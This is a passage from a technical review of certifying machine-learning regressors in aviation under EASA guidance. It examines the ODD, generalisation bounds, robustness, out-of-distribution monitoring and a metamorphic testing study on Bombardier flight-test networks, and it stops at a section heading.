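| DA-04, DM-01 | Set data quality requirements, then collect data that meet them and fit the ODD | Counts of flight-test points in each part of the ODD |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Provide quantified bounds on generalisation, then verify them on the test set | A limit on the average error for new inputs, with a confidence level |
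| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | A comparison of networks trained on slightly different data |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across the ODD | Tests or proofs that small input changes cause only small output changes |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Tests in rare conditions and with faulty inputs |

None of these objectives sets a pass threshold or mentions adversarial testing by name. Only DA-02 mentions OOD inputs, and it requires the system to detect them. Test methods belong in the anticipated means of compliance, which EASA expects to complete using research, certification projects and standards such as ED-324. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, observes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, and says that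 how to achieve the objectives is an open question.

Objective LM-02 requires the applicant to set the measures of robustness and stability, and their acceptable levels, as part of the requirements for the learning process. Leaving these levels to the applicant makes sense for a regressor, because an error of 1 degree may be harmless in a cruise display but dangerous in a stall warning. However, an applicant who sets the levels after seeing the results can always pass. The W-shaped process guards against this only if the applicant fixes the levels in step 3 and explains any later change.

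### Operating domain and data

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned constituent, which is usually the same or narrower. A developer may narrow the ODD to the conditions in which the model meets its requirements, and EASA suggests that the developer could stop once the model achieves the required performance. An adversarial search can help draw the boundary. If most of its counterexamples come from heavy, slow flight with the flaps out, the developer can either collect more data there or exclude that region. But excluding it may leave the crew without the estimate when they most need it.

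In a flight envelope, the range of one parameter often depends on the value of another. An airliner might fly at 340 knots with its flaps in, but only at 175 knots with them fully out. If the developer specified speed and flap setting separately, the ODD would include 300 knots with full flaps, which no pilot should fly. Tests might then find failures that don't matter in practice, while averaging results over the whole ODD could hide failures that do. Under DA-07, EASA expects experts to review the ranges and how they depend on each other.

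Objective DA-04 requires the developer to specify, among other things, the "completeness and representativeness of the data sets". EASA sets no minimum number of data points and no rule for how densely they must cover the ODD. An applicant with a data set as sparse as the one in *SmOOD* might argue that it is large enough for a smooth function in which only a few inputs matter much, but would need evidence of that smoothness from a source other than the network.

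Developers may fill gaps with synthetic data, including output from models and digital twins. For a performance regressor, this would usually mean adding simulation runs to the flight-test points. The developer then has to show that the simulation is accurate where flight-test data are missing, which is where its accuracy is hardest to check.

Ordinary data cleaning can also distort the data or remove useful points. For a missing value, EASA mentions deleting the row or filling the gap, generally with the average of the data. Suppose the temperature is missing from a point flown at 35,000 feet, where the standard temperature is about −54 °C, and the average over all test points is −15 °C. The filled-in value would be about 39 degrees too warm, and the network would learn from a flight condition that never occurred. Removing outliers can delete the only point from a rare condition because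 it looks like an outlier. EASA does require developers to check that the data still meet their quality requirements after each such operation.

EASA also bases learning assurance on three separate and independent data sets. The smaller of Ben Braiek and colleagues' flight-test data sets had only 90 points. If a developer set aside 15 of them for the final test and the model met its tolerance on all 15, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, even if the points were a random sample of the conditions in service. Rotating the held-out portion uses scarce data better, but it leaves no untouched set for the final test.

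### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a statement that, with a stated confidence, the model's average error on new inputs will not exceed some value. One simple version uses the average absolute error on $n$ test points:

$$\text{average error on new inputs}\;\le\;\text{average error on the test set}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest error that can occur, and $\alpha$ is the probability that the bound is wrong. If $M$ is 5 degrees and $\alpha$ is 5%, the bound adds 0.53 degrees to the measured error for a test set of 134 points, a tenth of Bombardier's larger data set. For nine points, a tenth of the smaller set, it adds 2.04 degrees. For a model with a measured average error of 0.5 degrees, the bound would then be about 2.5 degrees, which is probably too loose to be useful in a compliance case.

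EASA does not prescribe this formula. It is valid only if the developer did not use the test points to choose the model and if those points are independent draws from the conditions the model will meet in service. Flight-test points don't meet the second requirement because they cluster in certain conditions. The formula also bounds only the average error, so an applicant could satisfy LM-04 with a correct bound and still know little about the error in the region that matters most to safety.

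EASA calls the anticipated means of compliance for this objective "even less mature" for unsupervised learning, which implies that it is not fully mature for supervised learning either. EASA also admits more generally that current machine learning technology may not yet be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

### Stability and robustness

Research papers use "local robustness" for largely what EASA calls the stability of the trained model. EASA's robustness objective, LM-13, covers adverse conditions, which is closer to the meaning of robustness in DO-178C. Evidence from a successful test with 1-knot input changes therefore probably belongs under the stability objective rather than LM-13.

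LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, which is how much the trained model changes when the training data change slightly. To test it, a developer could train the angle-of-attack network 20 times, leave out a different random tenth of the data each time, and compare the 20 predictions throughout the ODD. If they agree to within 0.2 degrees in cruise but differ by 3 degrees in heavy, slow flight, the data do not determine the answer there. Retraining such small networks takes little computation. The comparison needs no true values, so it can also cover conditions that nobody has flown. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all 20 networks may make the same mistake.

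For LM-12, the developer would need a tolerance, such as 0.5 degrees for a 1-knot change, and evidence that the model stays within it across the ODD, not only at the flight-test points. An adversarial search can find violations of the tolerance, but only formal verification can prove that there are none, and only for small enough networks and regions. Sensor accuracy is a sensible basis for the size of the input change, because a test with 1-knot changes is too weak if the airspeed sensor can be wrong by 3 knots.

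Adverse conditions include rare inputs as well as small disturbances. EASA expects developers to identify edge cases, which are rare values of one parameter, and corner cases, which are rare combinations of several. An aircraft near its maximum weight with its centre of gravity at the forward limit is a corner case. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A random test set would contain few such cases, so the developer has to look for them deliberately. If there is no true value for measuring the error, the developer can still check sensitivity rules.

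Under some adverse conditions, even a perfect regressor gives a wrong estimate. Suppose the airspeed sensor freezes at 180 knots while the aircraft slows to 140. At 140 knots the wing needs a lift coefficient of 1.5, but the network receives 180 knots as its input and predicts the angle of attack for a coefficient of about 0.9. If the coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree, the estimate is about 6 degrees too low as the aircraft approaches the stall. Every input is within its permitted range, and the network's answer is correct for the inputs it received. Improving the network's local robustness would not help, so the developer has to design the wider system to compare the airspeed with other sensors.

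### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

The evidence discussed so far holds only while the model operates within its ODD, so DA-02 also calls for requirements on monitoring the ODD and detecting OOD inputs in service. The simplest monitor checks each input against its permitted range. It would accept an altitude of 39,000 feet with an outside temperature of 30 °C because each value is within its range, even though the two never occur together. A better monitor checks combinations of inputs, for instance by measuring the distance from the current input to the nearest training points.

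To support such a monitor, a developer would have to report how often it misses unfamiliar inputs and how often it raises false alarms. DA-02 sets no limit for either. If a monitor checks the inputs once a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it will interrupt the angle-of-attack estimate about every 2.8 hours on average, and crews would soon learn to ignore it. The developer also has to specify what happens after an alarm, such as switching to a conventional estimate.

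An input monitor cannot detect a change in the aircraft itself. If an operator fits new wingtips, the same speed and weight may require a different angle of attack, even though the inputs still resemble the training data. DA-02 therefore also includes monitoring the model's performance, and EASA wants developers to look for model drift in recorded data, which requires an independent measurement to compare with the predictions. Angle-of-attack vanes could supply one, but there is no equivalent check for a quantity such as maximum take-off weight, which nobody measures in flight.

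### How criticality and AI level change the demands

The strictest limit in Issue 02 applies regardless of test results. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no item at development assurance level A or B, the two highest levels. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. EASA gives limited operating experience with its guidance as one reason and says it will revisit the restriction.

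Applicants cannot easily avoid this restriction through system design. In conventional systems, an independent backup may justify developing one item to a lower level than the function it serves. EASA rules out such reductions for items within AI/ML constituents. If the safety assessment assigns level B to an angle-of-attack function, a learned estimator is therefore inadmissible for now, however many adversarial tests it has passed.

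Among the permitted levels of criticality, EASA expects the training, validation and test data to be fully independent at the higher levels, but may allow some of the test data to overlap with the other two sets in a low-criticality application. This overlap weakens robustness evidence, since a network usually performs best on data used to develop it. EASA always requires the full initial analysis of the application, including its safety and security assessments.

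The AI level is a separate scale that describes who makes and carries out decisions. At level 1 the system supports a person, who decides and acts. At level 2 it can act automatically under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it has full authority. EASA's September paper also describes a level 0, for automated analysis with no direct user and no link to decisions. A network that displays angle of attack to the pilot would be at level 1. If its output can trigger an automatic nose-down command that the pilot can override, the system as a whole might be at level 2. Moving from level 1 to level 2 mainly adds objectives on how people and the system work together. The regressor's numerical accuracy may matter more at level 2, because nobody checks the number before the system acts, but the assurance level should already reflect that added risk.

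### Offline engineering tools

Issue 02 covers machine learning in "safety-related or environment-related applications" across all the domains EASA regulates. In its ordinary meaning, that phrase does not include a surrogate that ranks wing shapes in a design office, and the objectives for ODD monitoring in service would make little sense for such a tool. EASA's more recent statement on tools, which ties qualification to reliance on unverified outputs, is the better guide here.

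A model can be in scope even if it runs offline. The use cases in Issue 02 include planning corrosion inspections and detecting damage in X-ray images, neither of which involves a model on board an aircraft. The use case closest to a performance regressor comes from air traffic management, where a learned model improves predictions of aircraft climb and descent rates. EASA also lists estimating engine thrust and flight emissions as a use case for environmental protection. But a manufacturer could train nearly the same regressor for early design studies, and the objectives would not apply to it there.

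## Experiments that search for violations of flight physics

Engineers can check whether a regressor's outputs are consistent with each other even when they do not know the correct outputs. The most detailed experiment of this kind on aircraft data is by Ben Braiek and colleagues, who posted it in September 2022. They trained two networks on Bombardier's flight-test data and searched for flight conditions in which a prediction changed in a direction that contradicts flight physics. They then retrained the networks on the violations they found.

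Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) illustrates it with a program that calculates sin x. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can run the program on 0.7 and π − 0.7 and check that the results agree. If they differ, the program has a fault, but both could be wrong even if they agree. Sensitivity rules work the same way, because a tester can know whether the angle of attack is larger at 150 or 156 knots without knowing either angle.

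### The two networks and their data

The inputs to the angle-of-attack network are calibrated airspeed (the indicator's reading, corrected for instrument errors), weight, slat position and flap angle. Slats and flaps are surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing that crews extend to fly slowly. All 1,338 flight points come from steady, nearly level flight, in which lift roughly equals weight.

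The other network models wing anti-icing. Many jets prevent ice by blowing hot air from the engines through the front edge of the wing, which works if the metal skin there stays warm enough. The network predicts the skin temperature at two sensors, A and B. Its inputs are angle of attack, true airspeed, altitude, the pressure and temperature of the hot air as it enters the wing, the outside air temperature, slat position and flap angle. It has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which give it roughly 44,000 weights. Ben Braiek and colleagues had 90 flight points for this network, so it has nearly 500 weights for every flight point.

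To stretch the 90 points, the engineers wrote rules for generating artificial ones:

- If the outside air and the hot air both become warmer by the same amount, up to 10 degrees, the skin becomes warmer by that amount too.
- If the hot air has no pressure, none flows, and the skin takes the temperature of the outside air.
- At zero airspeed, no passing air cools the skin, so it takes the temperature of the hot air.
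- With the system off, the skin takes the temperature of the outside air.

During training, the program applied one of these rules to about half the points, chosen at random. The rule for zero airspeed describes a condition that never occurs in flight, but it gives the network a fixed value at the edge of its domain.

The network's inputs include neither the amount of liquid water in the air nor the size of the droplets. It therefore cannot distinguish a flight in dry air from one through an icing cloud with the same speed, altitude and temperatures, even though water that strikes a hot wing cools it. A manufacturer could use the network to study how the system heats the wing, but would need another model to show that the wing stays free of ice.

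### Critical point analysis and the scarcity of anti-icing data

Some test points, such as those for anti-icing, can take a pilot tens of minutes to produce, and the system must stay in a precise configuration throughout. Manufacturers use critical point analysis to justify flying only a few points.

Ben Braiek and colleagues cite the rules for engine icing as their example. Under § 33.68, the FAA requires an engine manufacturer to use this method to analyse the complete range of icing conditions. The manufacturer must then demonstrate, by test, analysis or both, that the engine runs acceptably at the most critical points. In the process described in the FAA's *Turbojet, Turboprop, Turboshaft, and Turbofan Engine Induction System Icing and Ice Ingestion* (2014), engineers combine the icing conditions with the aircraft's speeds and the engine's power settings. For each combination, they calculate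 how much water strikes each surface, how much of it freezes, and how much heat a protected surface needs. The combinations with the worst results become the test points.

For wings, the corresponding guidance is the FAA's *Aircraft Ice Protection* (2006). It lists 32 combinations of temperature, droplet size and water content that a typical analysis should consider, and the manufacturer has to combine these with altitudes, speeds and power settings. One likely critical point is a descent with the engines at idle, when they supply the least hot air. The manufacturer then flies in dry air to measure the temperature of the heated surfaces and compare it with the calculation. Next, it flies in natural icing, aiming for the critical points. But crews can't control the weather, and the FAA accepts that testing every critical point in natural icing may be impractical.

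The FAA warns that the analysis "is not meant to replace testing", even with this physical calculation behind the test points. A neural network has no such calculation behind it, and sensitivity rules replace only a small part of it.

### What the rules require

The study has three rules for angle of attack and five for skin temperature. The table combines each pair of opposite rules in one row.

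| Prediction | Change in the inputs | Required change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Lower speed, higher weight, flaps and slats retracted (or all reversed) | Rise (or fall) |
| Angle of attack | Speed and weight almost unchanged | Almost none |
| Skin temperature, system on | Higher altitude, warmer outside air, hotter air at higher pressure in the wing, lower speed, smaller angle of attack (or all reversed) | Rise (or fall) |
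| Skin temperature, system off | Warmer outside air, higher pressure in the wing, smaller angle of attack (or all reversed) | Rise (or fall) |
| Skin temperature, on or off | All inputs in the rules almost unchanged | Almost none |

Each rule has a physical reason. For instance, higher pressure pushes more hot air through the wing, faster flight carries more heat away from the skin, and thinner air at altitude carries away less. Ben Braiek and colleagues left slats and flaps out of the temperature rules because their effect depends on exactly where the sensor is. The rules that require almost no change are a form of local robustness. They reflect an expectation that the real system responds smoothly, and experts chose their bounds.

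These rules can detect a response in the wrong direction, but not one that is too small. A rule that requires a rise counts a prediction as a violation only if it falls by more than the tolerance, so a network that always predicts 5 degrees also passes these tests.

The rules also apply only when all the changes push the output in the same direction. With the anti-icing system on, the rules involve six inputs. If all six change, there are 64 combinations of rises and falls, and the rules cover two of them. For example, if speed and weight both rise, no rule determines whether the angle of attack should rise or fall.

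Engineers could close much of this gap for angle of attack. According to the study, neither system has an invariance grounded in physics, but the study's assumption that lift equals weight implies an approximate one. With the flaps and slats fixed, the angle depends mainly on weight divided by the square of speed, so an aircraft of 60 tonnes at 150 knots needs about the same angle as one of 72.6 tonnes at 165 knots. A test based on this relation would cover many of the cases in which speed and weight rise together, and a network that responds too weakly to one of them would fail it. The relation is less accurate at high speeds, where air compresses noticeably.

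Some of the rules may be wrong outside ordinary operation. Slats mainly delay the stall and add little lift at a given angle of attack. Crews usually extend them together with the flaps, which do add lift, so the angle is normally lower with both extended. If the program extends the slats alone, the angle may hardly change or even rise, and a reported violation could be due to a fault in the rule. The rule for skin temperature with the system off may miss real violations. No hot air flows, so pressure in the wing should make no difference, but the rule would accept a prediction that rises with pressure.

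Bombardier's engineers said that it is hard to determine where such rules apply in more complex systems, because several simultaneous changes, or one large change, can have combined effects that no single rule predicts.

### Searching for violations

The program searches around each flight point as follows:

1. It chooses a flight point and a rule.
2. It derives bounds for the search. If the rule requires an input to rise, the candidates range from its current value to the highest expected one. Inputs that the rule does not mention stay fixed, apart from a small allowance for sensor noise.
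3. It generates a set of candidates at random within these bounds.
4. It discards candidates outside the flight envelope and scores the others by how far the prediction deviates from the rule.
5. It records every candidate whose deviation exceeds the tolerance.
6. It uses the scores to create new candidates and returns to step 4, until it has completed the set number of rounds.

Ben Braiek and colleagues took the flight envelope from Bombardier's internal specifications. These limit the airspeeds and outside temperatures that can occur at each altitude, and set lower speed limits when the flaps and slats are extended. Without these limits, the program would report failures in conditions that no aircraft meets.

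For a flight point $x$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$, the deviation is

$$
\text{dev}(x,\hat{x})=\begin{cases} f(x)-f(\hat{x}) & \text{if the output should rise}\\ f(\hat{x})-f(x) & \text{if the output should fall}\\ |f(x)-f(\hat{x})| & \text{if the output should stay constant}\end{cases}
$$

Suppose an aircraft of 62 tonnes flies at 150 knots, and the network predicts an angle of attack of 6.0 degrees. The program then tests 61 tonnes at 156 knots. The aircraft is now lighter and faster, so the angle must fall, but the network predicts 6.4 degrees. If the tolerance is 0.2 degrees, the program records this deviation of 0.4 degrees as a violation.

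The score understates the fault. The wing now needs a lift coefficient about 9% lower. If the coefficient was 1.2 and rises by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack, the true angle falls by about 1.1 degrees. The predicted angle rose by 0.4 degrees, so its change was wrong by about 1.5 degrees, but the score counts only the 0.4-degree rise.

The bounds are much wider than those of a typical local robustness test. In this example, the candidates could include 48 tonnes at 240 knots, if the flap setting allowed that speed. The true angle there would be about 8 degrees lower, so the network would have to be wrong by more than that to violate the rule. Smaller errors violate the rule only near the original point, where random sampling rarely puts candidates. This is one reason to use the scores to guide the search.

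Ben Braiek and colleagues compared two guided methods with random sampling. Particle swarm optimisation treats the candidates as a swarm moving through the space of flight conditions. In its standard form, each candidate's position $x$ and velocity $v$ change as follows:

$$
v \leftarrow w\,v+\varphi_p r_1(p-x)+\varphi_g r_2(g-x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+v
$$

Here $p$ is the best position that this candidate has found, $g$ is the best that any candidate has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The study set $w$ to 0.8, $\varphi_p$ to 0.65 and $\varphi_g$ to 0.75. Suppose a candidate is at 170 knots with a velocity of +4, its own best position is 165 knots, and the swarm's best is 158 knots. If both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is 3.2 − 1.6 − 4.5, or about −2.9, and the candidate moves to about 167 knots. The swarm gradually gathers where the deviations are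 largest.

The other guided method, a genetic algorithm, selects high-scoring candidates as parents and combines them. A new candidate might take its speed and weight from one parent and its flap and slat settings from the other. The algorithm also changes some values at random to keep exploring.

Both methods normally search for a single best solution. Ben Braiek and colleagues modified them to record every violation found during the search, because they wanted many cases for retraining.

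### What the searches found

The table gives the results of the larger search, in which each method generated about 903,000 candidates around the training points and 100,000 around the held-out points. The violation counts are averages over ten ways of dividing the data.

| Network and search method | Violations, training points | Violations, held-out points | Candidates inside the envelope | Duplicates among violations |
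|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, swarm | 25,134 | 2,828 | 44% | 32% |
| Angle of attack, random | 3,186 | 340 | 31% | 0% |
| Angle of attack, genetic | 2,161 | 209 | 28% | 10% |
| Skin temperature, swarm | 3,885 | 400 | 99% | 82% |
| Skin temperature, random | 67 | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| Skin temperature, genetic | 56 | 12 | 82% | 35% |

The swarm search found about 8 times as many violations as random sampling in the angle-of-attack network and 58 times as many in the anti-icing network. Random sampling alone might have made the anti-icing network look almost free of faults. The genetic algorithm did no better than random sampling in most comparisons, which surprised Ben Braiek and colleagues. Fewer of its candidates stayed inside the flight envelope, so it had fewer valid chances to find a violation. This ranking may not hold for other networks or other genetic algorithm settings.

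Violations made up about the same share of candidates around held-out points as around training points. For the swarm search on the angle-of-attack network, the share was 2.8% in both cases. Violations therefore occur near familiar points as well as unfamiliar ones. Training fits the network at its data points but does little to control its output between them.

The violation counts depend on how many candidates the search tries, so they are not failure rates. When Ben Braiek and colleagues tried 2.5 times as many candidates around the training points, the swarm search found 2.7 times as many violations in the angle-of-attack network and 3.5 times as many in the anti-icing network, with no sign of levelling off. The study also treats two violations as duplicates only if their inputs are identical, so candidates at 156.00 and 156.01 knots count separately. The 25,134 cases could therefore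 come from a few faulty regions that the swarm visited repeatedly. The number and location of those regions would be more useful than the total to an engineer deciding where to fly the next test.

Random sampling comes closest to measuring a violation rate. About 31% of its 903,000 candidates for the angle-of-attack network were inside the envelope, and roughly 1.1% of those were violations. For the anti-icing network, the violation rate among valid candidates was about 1 in 12,000. These rates depend on the bounds and tolerances, and they give every part of the search space equal weight, regardless of how often aircraft fly there. They don't show that the anti-icing network is over a hundred times more reliable, because it has far fewer flight points and its errors in ordinary use are large, at about 4 °C for sensor A and 7.5 °C for sensor B.

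The angle-of-attack network passed most tests in which its inputs barely changed. The anti-icing network often failed these tests, which Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the system and the shortage of data. The angle-of-attack network's failures were split almost equally between rules that required its output to rise and rules that required it to fall.

It also broke rules that required a fall in temperature more often than rules that required a rise. Ben Braiek and colleagues point out that most of the flight points have warm skin, because the system was working, and that the search for falling temperatures leads into rare, colder conditions. Errors in this direction are dangerous because if the predicted temperature rises as conditions become colder, an engineer could conclude that the wing is protected when it is not.

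### Retraining on the violations

Retraining on failed tests is common in machine learning. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024) distinguishes changes to an input that preserve its label from changes that do not. If a picture of a runway still shows a runway after a small change, the developer can add the changed picture to the training data with the old label. In the example above, however, the engineer knows only that the true angle of attack at 61 tonnes and 156 knots is below the angle at the original point.

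Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving in the wrong direction. For rules that require a rise or fall, it is

$$
R=\big(\max(\text{tol},\,\text{dev})-\text{tol}\big)^2
$$

In the example, the penalty is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04. A deviation of 0.2 degrees or less would have had no penalty. For rules that require a constant output, the penalty is max(tol², dev²) − tol², which gives 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 for the same numbers, three times as much.

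The tolerance matters because the flight data contain sensor noise. According to Bombardier's engineers, the penalty in an early version without a tolerance made the network follow the theoretical rules too strictly on noisy measurements.

During retraining, the algorithm minimises the ordinary squared error plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the program recalculates for every batch of data. It does so by comparing the penalty with the network's original error and choosing a power of ten that brings the two to a similar size. From the formula in the published pseudo-code, the weighted penalty always lies between a tenth of the original error and the whole of it. (The line of that code that adds up the total multiplies the weight by the data error instead of the penalty. This is presumably a misprint, since a program that followed it would not penalise the violations at all.)

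For example, if the original error is 0.25, a penalty of 4 receives a weight of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.04 receives a weight of 1, so both contribute 0.04 to the total. This prevents a few severe violations from dominating the first steps, but the weighted penalty does not shrink as the violations become smaller. The algorithm may therefore continue to lose accuracy in order to remove deviations only just beyond the tolerance.

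The table shows how many violations around held-out flight points remained after retraining, and how the error on the original held-out data changed. For skin temperature, it gives the errors for sensors A and B.

| Network and source of violations | Known violations before | After | Removed | RMSE before | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 85.5% | 0.498° | 0.996° |
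| Angle of attack, random | 5,267 | 1,012 | 80.8% | 0.498° | 0.497° |
| Angle of attack, genetic | 2,850 | 636 | 77.7% | 0.498° | 0.444° |
| Skin temperature, swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 99.9% | 4.09 / 7.52 °C | 4.42 / 6.83 °C |
| Skin temperature, random | 509 | 0 | 100% | 4.09 / 7.52 °C | 4.73 / 7.92 °C |
| Skin temperature, genetic | 459 | 4 | 99.1% | 4.09 / 7.52 °C | 3.98 / 7.16 °C |

The counts before retraining are far higher than those from the search on held-out points. For the swarm search on angle of attack, the counts are 39,551 and 2,828 respectively. The study does not explain the difference, so the percentages are more informative than the totals.

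Those percentages are evidence that the networks learned something general, because the violations used in the check came from different flight points than the ones used for retraining. But the check has a serious gap, because Ben Braiek and colleagues tested the retrained networks only on violations they had found in the original networks and did not search the retrained networks for new ones.

Retraining can move a violation rather than remove it. Suppose the original network has a false bump in its predictions at 156 knots, and retraining moves the bump to 163 knots. Rechecking the recorded violations at 156 knots would show that all of them are gone, but a fresh search would find the bump at its new location. This possibility does not show that retraining failed, but the 99.9% removal rate is not evidence that the anti-icing network now obeys the rules almost everywhere. A fresh search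 with the same budget would have given a much better estimate of how often it still breaks them.

The near-perfect results for the anti-icing network may also reflect an easier check, since similar violations are easier to correct together. Ben Braiek and colleagues suggest that, with 90 flight points and many inputs, the violations covered little of the input space and were less diverse than those in the angle-of-attack network.

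### Consistency against accuracy

Retraining on the swarm's violations made the angle-of-attack network more consistent with the known cases but doubled its error on the flight data. Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute the larger error to the number of violations. The swarm supplied about 21 artificial cases for every real training point. The genetic algorithm supplied about 2, and retraining on those reduced the error by 11%.

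The number of cases cannot fully explain the changes in error. In the anti-icing network, the swarm supplied about 48 cases per training point, yet the error for sensor B fell by 9%. The 67 cases from random sampling increased the errors for both sensors, while the 56 from the genetic algorithm reduced them. Some of these smaller differences may be due to chance, because each data split had only nine held-out points, and the study does not report how much the results varied between runs.

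The doubled error could also mean that the network became less responsive to its inputs. Since the rules do not penalise a response that is too small, the algorithm can remove violations by flattening the predictions. Flatter predictions would underestimate the angle of attack in slow, heavy flight and overestimate it in fast, light flight, which would raise the RMSE. A plot of the predicted angle against speed before and after retraining would show whether this happened, but the study does not include one.

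The Bombardier engineers preferred a consistent network with an error of 1 degree to an inconsistent one with an error of 0.5 degrees. This preference matches the swarm result almost exactly, so they may have been judging a result they already had rather than setting a limit in advance. Their preference was conditional on specialists confirming that the larger error is acceptable for the system in question.

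The two senior engineers interviewed for the study, one from aircraft performance and one from thermodynamics, saw the search as an automated version of work they already do. When engineers validate a model, they ask how a quantity would change if an input rose by, say, 1%, and compare the answer with their expectations. The program runs many such checks and reports the unexpected results. The engineers also wanted to control the balance between consistency and accuracy themselves. Ben Braiek and colleagues responded by adding a setting that multiplies the penalty's weight, but they did not report results for different values.

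Retraining on the genetic algorithm's cases removed 78% of the known violations and also improved accuracy, but this does not show that it avoids the trade-off. Ben Braiek and colleagues tested each retrained network only on violations found by the search method that had supplied its training cases. The network retrained on genetic cases was tested on 2,850 known violations. They did not report how it performed on the 39,551 from the swarm search, and it might still fail most of those. A fair comparison would require testing all the retrained networks on the same violations and then running the swarm search on each one.

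For now, the study gives good evidence that networks with a reasonable RMSE can violate basic flight physics, and that a guided search finds many more violations than random sampling. It gives weaker evidence that retraining corrects the fault.

### Later work on testing physical relations

No known published replication uses another manufacturer's flight-test data. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because manufacturers rarely publish such data or the tests they run on it.

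The closest later work concerns airflow simulation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict the flow around a cylinder, and also applied their method to a wing section, in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*. They concentrated on how to decide when a broken rule proves that the network is at fault, which the Bombardier study left largely to its experts.

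They accept a rule only if it has a physical or software basis, its preconditions hold, and the boundary conditions and outputs remain comparable after the change. The tolerance must also exceed the numerical error of the measurement. For the wing section, their method rejected a rule that treats air as incompressible, because the air in that simulation compresses and a network could therefore break the rule and still be correct. By the same standard, an engineer would have to restrict the Bombardier rule on slats to the slat and flap combinations that crews use.

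Li and colleagues also found that a surrogate with a low average error can still commit large violations. One surrogate with a median error of about 2% for a single time step broke a mirror-symmetry relation by roughly an order of magnitude. The relation held only approximately in their set-up, so they treated it as a stress test rather than an exact rule.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted ten faults into the software to see which rules would detect them. One rule requires the network to make the same prediction when the points of the simulation grid are renumbered. It detected none of the faults, because the network's structure guaranteed a pass. Aircraft engineers could use the same technique to find out whether their sensitivity rules are too weak. For example, they could flatten a network's response to speed and check whether any test fails.

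Engineers have also applied metamorphic tests to neural networks that calculate how to run electrical grids. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) calls its results "sampled counterexamples", a term that also fits the violations in the Bombardier study. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) limits its experiments to power systems. These studies suggest the method works in other branches of engineering, but they provide no evidence about aircraft performance models.

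Engineers could also build the rules into the network instead of searching for violations. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) explains that a feedforward network's output cannot fall when an input rises if its weights are never negative and its activation functions never decrease. For angle of attack, an engineer could reverse the signs of the speed, flap angle and slat position inputs and leave aircraft weight unchanged. The network would then obey both directional rules throughout the flight envelope.

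Such a network may fit the data poorly. With the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, it can represent only convex functions, and even weight divided by speed squared is not convex in both variables together. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* proposes a more flexible design that can approximate any monotonic function, though the paper uses it to prove that control systems stay out of unsafe states. On the Bombardier data, a network with this design would have no directional violations, so engineers could judge it mainly by its error. But it would also enforce the rule on slats, where the rule may be wrong, and no search for violations would reveal the mistake.

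## Experiments on inputs outside the training distribution

The Bombardier flight-test experiment found faults close to conditions that pilots had flown. Engineers also want to know how a regressor behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and whether they can detect a bad prediction before relying on it. Experiments on these questions are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which inputs to call out-of-distribution (OOD).

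### What counts as out-of-distribution

Suppose engineers train a take-off weight surrogate on wings with aspect ratios between 8 and 12. The surrogate predicts the weight to within 1% for a new wing with an aspect ratio of 13, but is 8% off for another with an aspect ratio of 10. Only the first wing is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the term means far from the training data, and only the second is if it means badly predicted.

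| An input is OOD if | What engineers need to apply the label | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| It is far from the training data | A way to measure distance | Whether errors grow away from the data |
| It belongs to an aircraft type left out of training | A list of types | How well the model transfers to new aircraft |
| Its prediction error exceeds a margin | The true output | Whether a detector finds bad predictions |

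Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the error-based version its own name, out-of-model-scope. The scope of a model is the set of inputs on which it is correct. A regressor is almost never exactly correct, so its scope needs a margin $m$:

$$D_f=\{x:\ |f(x)-y(x)|\le m\}$$

Here $y(x)$ is the true output. This set changes whenever engineers retrain the model, whereas an input's distance from the data does not. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it rejects. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar inputs will reject some good predictions and accept bad ones on familiar inputs. Their experiments used image classifiers, but a monitor for a regressor can make both errors too.

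Distance from the training data is also ambiguous when there are many inputs. If a design has 15 variables, each spread evenly and independently over its range, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them falls in the outermost 5% of its range. Someone therefore has to decide how much a single extreme value should count towards a design's distance.

In aviation, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) proposes separate monitors for inputs outside the operational design domain, inputs inside it but unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model itself behaves abnormally, with runway detection as the test case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in another sense, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the network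 relies on. An applicant who reports a detection rate under EASA's monitoring objectives would therefore have to say what the monitor detects.

### How SmOOD flags suspect predictions

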